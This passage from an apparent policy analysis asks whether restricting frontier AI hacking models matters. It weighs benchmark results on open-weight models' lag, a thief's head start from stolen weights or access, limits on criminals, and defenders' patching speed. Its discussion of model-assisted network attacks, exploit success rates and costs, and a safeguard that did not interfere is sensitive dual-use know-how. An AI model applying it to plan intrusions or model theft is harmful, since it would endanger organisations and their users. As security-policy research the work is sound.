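4. Defenders cannot adapt within that time.

The conclusion needs all four. If open-weight models were just as good at hacking, for example, nobody would gain much by stealing Mythos.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the best measurement of how far open-weight models trail private ones in hacking ability. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and got about as far in the network as Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released the two Claude models four to seven months earlier.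 For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The seven-month figure is less certain than the four-month one. AISI has only a few simulated networks, and it couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The lag could be longer for models like Mythos. AISI's comparison stops at private models from February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If open-weight models gain ten points a month on a test and are 50 points behind, they lag by five months. If the leader then suddenly gains an extra 70 points, they are 120 points behind and need a year to catch up at the same pace. Epoch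 AI also thinks this break in the trend makes the old lag a poor guide.

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July fit that worry. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 ran its own code in none of the 41 cases, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that the model had no verified successes against the current, off-the-shelf products in FrontierCyber.

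The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if filters keep answers about hacking out of the copied data, as Anthropic says happened when Zhipu tried to distil Fable.

But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't interfere. If that rate is right, an attacker who tried seven similar networks would have about an even chance of taking over at least one (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52 per cent). The best US models succeeded six or seven times in ten. So against small, poorly defended networks, the main advantage of a restricted model is fewer failed attempts.

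### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after its basic training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during this training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in post-training. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

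Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the standard protections on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
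| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also an open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Developers who want a model to program well apparently can't remove most of its hacking ability by leaving hacking material out of its training, probably because understanding why a program breaks helps with both programming and hacking. The removal also did little to limit attackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

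These are Moonshot's own figures. The test also supplies the flaw, so it is better evidence about attacks on unpatched software than about finding zero-days. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been publicly available for at least three months. Anyone can now test that claim, since the weights became public on 4 November.

The lag is also a few months on measures of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released.

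Raschka counts the lag from the day a private model became public, but a thief may get a restricted model earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months before it released Fable 5. Measured from that announcement, the lag was about seven months if K3.1 Pro was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview when its weights came out. Otherwise, the lag is longer and still growing.

### Many small models instead of one large one

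Some researchers doubt that access to one powerful model matters so much. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a system around several copies of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They tested it on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws, and it found all nine in about four minutes.

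Riegler and colleagues then removed the hand-made parts, such as patterns for recognising dangerous code and a set of test inputs. Without those, the model triggered none of the nine flaws and pointed to the right line for only two. Almost all of the system's success had come from conventional tools, which the researchers had refined over several versions against the same nine flaws. This is poor evidence that a group of small models can replace Mythos, and the researchers don't claim that it can. They argue that a test score measures the whole system, so a rule that restricts only the model misses part of what makes an attack work.

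Riegler and colleagues describe a better example, another team's system called AgentFlow. It used a much larger open-weight model and automatically redesigned the model's tools and instructions. In a week on 192 processors, it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. If each processor costs $3 an hour, the search would cost about $97,000, which is too much for most amateurs but affordable for a successful criminal gang.

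The first premise therefore still holds for reliable exploits and well-defended networks, where the best restricted models had a large lead in the summer. It is much weaker for attacks on unpatched software, and K3.1 Pro may have weakened it further.

### A thief's head start

The best support for the second premise is that outsiders used Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though they reportedly did nothing harmful with it. Up to August, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and one determined criminal failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. Curious people can evidently get in quickly, but it is much less clear that serious attackers can, or that they can keep access long enough to do damage.

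How much a thief gains from stealing a restricted model depends on when the theft happens. The thief's head start over people who wait for a free model of equal ability lasts from the theft until that free model is released. If the free model is already out when the theft happens, the thief has no head start.

| Lag (L) | Access on the day of release (T = 0) | Theft after six months (T = 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
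| 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The first two rows use AISI's measured range, and the third allows for a longer lag behind models like Mythos. If the lag is four to seven months, delaying a theft by half a year removes nearly all of the thief's advantage, even though the company still loses the model. Security measures that only slow a thief down can therefore be very useful.

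A thief's head start from one model is at most L − T. A stolen key that works for three weeks gives at most three weeks of use, however long the lag is. Someone who steals the weights loses part of the head start getting the model running. An intruder who copies a model two months before its release has a T of minus two, which adds two months to the head start. A contractor's login that nobody cancels could be more useful than a copy of the weights, because it may also give access to the next model, and the head start would then begin again.

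### What attackers would still lack

In some attacks, AI clearly supplied skills the attacker didn't have, as with the young man whose files OALABS examined. But he apparently made no money from his break-ins, and a better model wouldn't necessarily have changed that. Uren thinks the man could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own machines.

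Cheaper models also make stealing access to a powerful one less attractive. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a criminal who attacks small companies might prefer about 70 attempts with it to one with Opus for the same money.

If every criminal in the world had the best AI model, without filters, for one week, the number of break-ins would almost certainly jump. Serious harm might rise much less, because criminals need more than a way in to cause it.

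A gang that can negotiate with only four victims at a time wouldn't earn ten times as much by breaking into 40 companies instead of four. The people who launder its ransoms also couldn't suddenly handle ten times as much money without attracting attention. If thousands of gangs sold stolen data in the same week, the price of the data would fall. The gang could still earn more by picking the four richest of its 40 victims. The other 36 would have to clean up after the break-ins even if nobody asked them for money.

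Gangs would also compete for the same targets. The model could quickly find thousands of vulnerable companies, but someone would have to decide which ones had data worth stealing and could afford to pay. Many gangs would probably choose the same well-known companies, and one careless intruder could alert the victim to the others.

Fear of arrest would hold some people back. A criminal who avoids attacking hospitals because the police investigate those attacks harder would have the same reason to avoid them with a better model. Others might take more risks than usual because they think the police couldn't investigate everyone that week.

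The most dangerous criminals might spend the week without visibly attacking anyone, using the model to collect zero-days and plant backdoors in networks, then exploit them one at a time over the next year. Few criminals are that patient, but those who are could cause harm long after the owner cancels the stolen account, even if it worked for only a few days.

Spies and saboteurs face fewer of these limits. An intelligence agency doesn't need to launder a ransom, and its officers are unlikely to be arrested at home. People who want to erase a company's data, as some attackers did after the PHP emergency, don't need a buyer. But the most capable states already employ people who find zero-days, so a stolen model may save them time without giving them a new ability.

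The third premise is most convincing for organised criminals who have launderers, negotiators and lists of targets but few exploits of their own. Riegler and colleagues argue that such groups already have the expertise to build good tools around free models. Some probably do, but good tools don't guarantee the reliable exploits that Mythos can write. Less organised criminals would gain less because they would soon run into the other limits.

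### Whether defenders have time

Slow patching is the main support for the fourth premise. The main objection is that defenders can use restricted models too, and companies that update their customers' software automatically can fix it within weeks or even days. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with the strongest models to prepare before everyone else gets similar ones.

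The head-start formula can include defenders' repairs. Let A be the number of months after the restricted model's release that defenders need to repair most of what it could attack. A theft adds danger only until A or L, whichever comes first, because after A the thief has little left to attack, and after L everyone else has an equally good model.

Suppose a model is stolen on the day of its release and a free model matches it six months later. If defenders need three months to protect their systems, the theft adds three months of danger. If they need 18 months, the theft adds six months of danger, and for the next 12 months anyone with the free model can attack the same systems.

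The fourth premise is therefore true if defenders are very slow, but theft is then a smaller part of the problem. If small companies will take years to repair their systems, free models are a greater concern than stolen ones. Theft matters most for software that defenders could repair in a few months if they weren't attacked first. This probably includes browsers and large cloud services, but it doesn't include forgotten firewalls.

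### Restricting access or preparing for wide access

In June 2026, Uren called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He also thinks they should put less effort into filters and export bans and more into securing government and private systems.

That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. But supporters of restrictions could make the same call, because delaying attackers does little good if defenders don't prepare.

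Uren disputes the first premise because he expects the difference between restricted and free models to disappear soon. In June he cited a test of Kimi K2.5, which did well on structured security tasks but was behind at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro supports his view much better.

Rescorla also considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, and wants policy to focus on limiting the damage. He says restrictions will, at best, force well-funded attackers to run open-weight models on their own computers and get slightly worse results. Supporters of restrictions could accept nearly all of this, but they would dispute "slightly", given how far Kimi K3 trailed the best US models at writing exploits in July.

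Epoch AI argues that the restrictions have worked so far. It thinks the strongest models have mostly helped defenders, probably because few attackers could use them, and cites the large increase in serious flaws that companies have found and patched. It expects many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if such models become widely available.

Delaying attackers' access to a powerful model can be worthwhile even if they are certain to get it eventually. Suppose a restricted model could exploit 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders repair ten a month. If attackers get a similar model after six months instead of immediately, 40 flaws are left instead of 100. If defenders repair nothing, the delay prevents only the harm attackers would have caused in those six months, which may still be considerable.

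The delay can also repeat. By the time everyone has a model like Mythos 5, defenders with vetted access may have been checking their software with its successors for months. Attackers, using older models, would then stay behind as long as the lag lasts and defenders keep up with the repairs.

Uren himself defends temporary disruption in another part of his June newsletter. Police had just taken down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that used hacked websites to give criminals access to people's computers. Services like this often come back. Bumblebee, which spreads malware, returned within five months of a takedown, and another service within three. Uren compares takedowns to mowing a lawn, and still thinks they are worthwhile because rebuilding takes criminals time and effort.

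The same reasoning could apply to restricted models, but taking down a criminal network does almost no harm to honest people, while filters also block security researchers and the victims of attacks. Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions gain time, though they think mostly against particular exploits for particular products. They consider the restrictions necessary but not sufficient.

The two sides are therefore trying to make different premises of the argument false. Developers that restrict their models accept the first premise and try to make the second false by keeping attackers out for as long as the lag lasts. People who want to prepare for wide access think the first premise will soon be false anyway, and they try to make the fourth false by repairing systems faster. Both sides pay less attention to the third premise, although Britain's NCSC comes close to disputing it when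 it says that the current attack tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

The lag also depends on what open-weight developers choose to release. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and China has drafted export controls on some AI hacking tools. If every developer followed Moonshot's principle, open-weight models would always stay at least a little behind the restricted ones. But a single developer could publish a stronger model, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.
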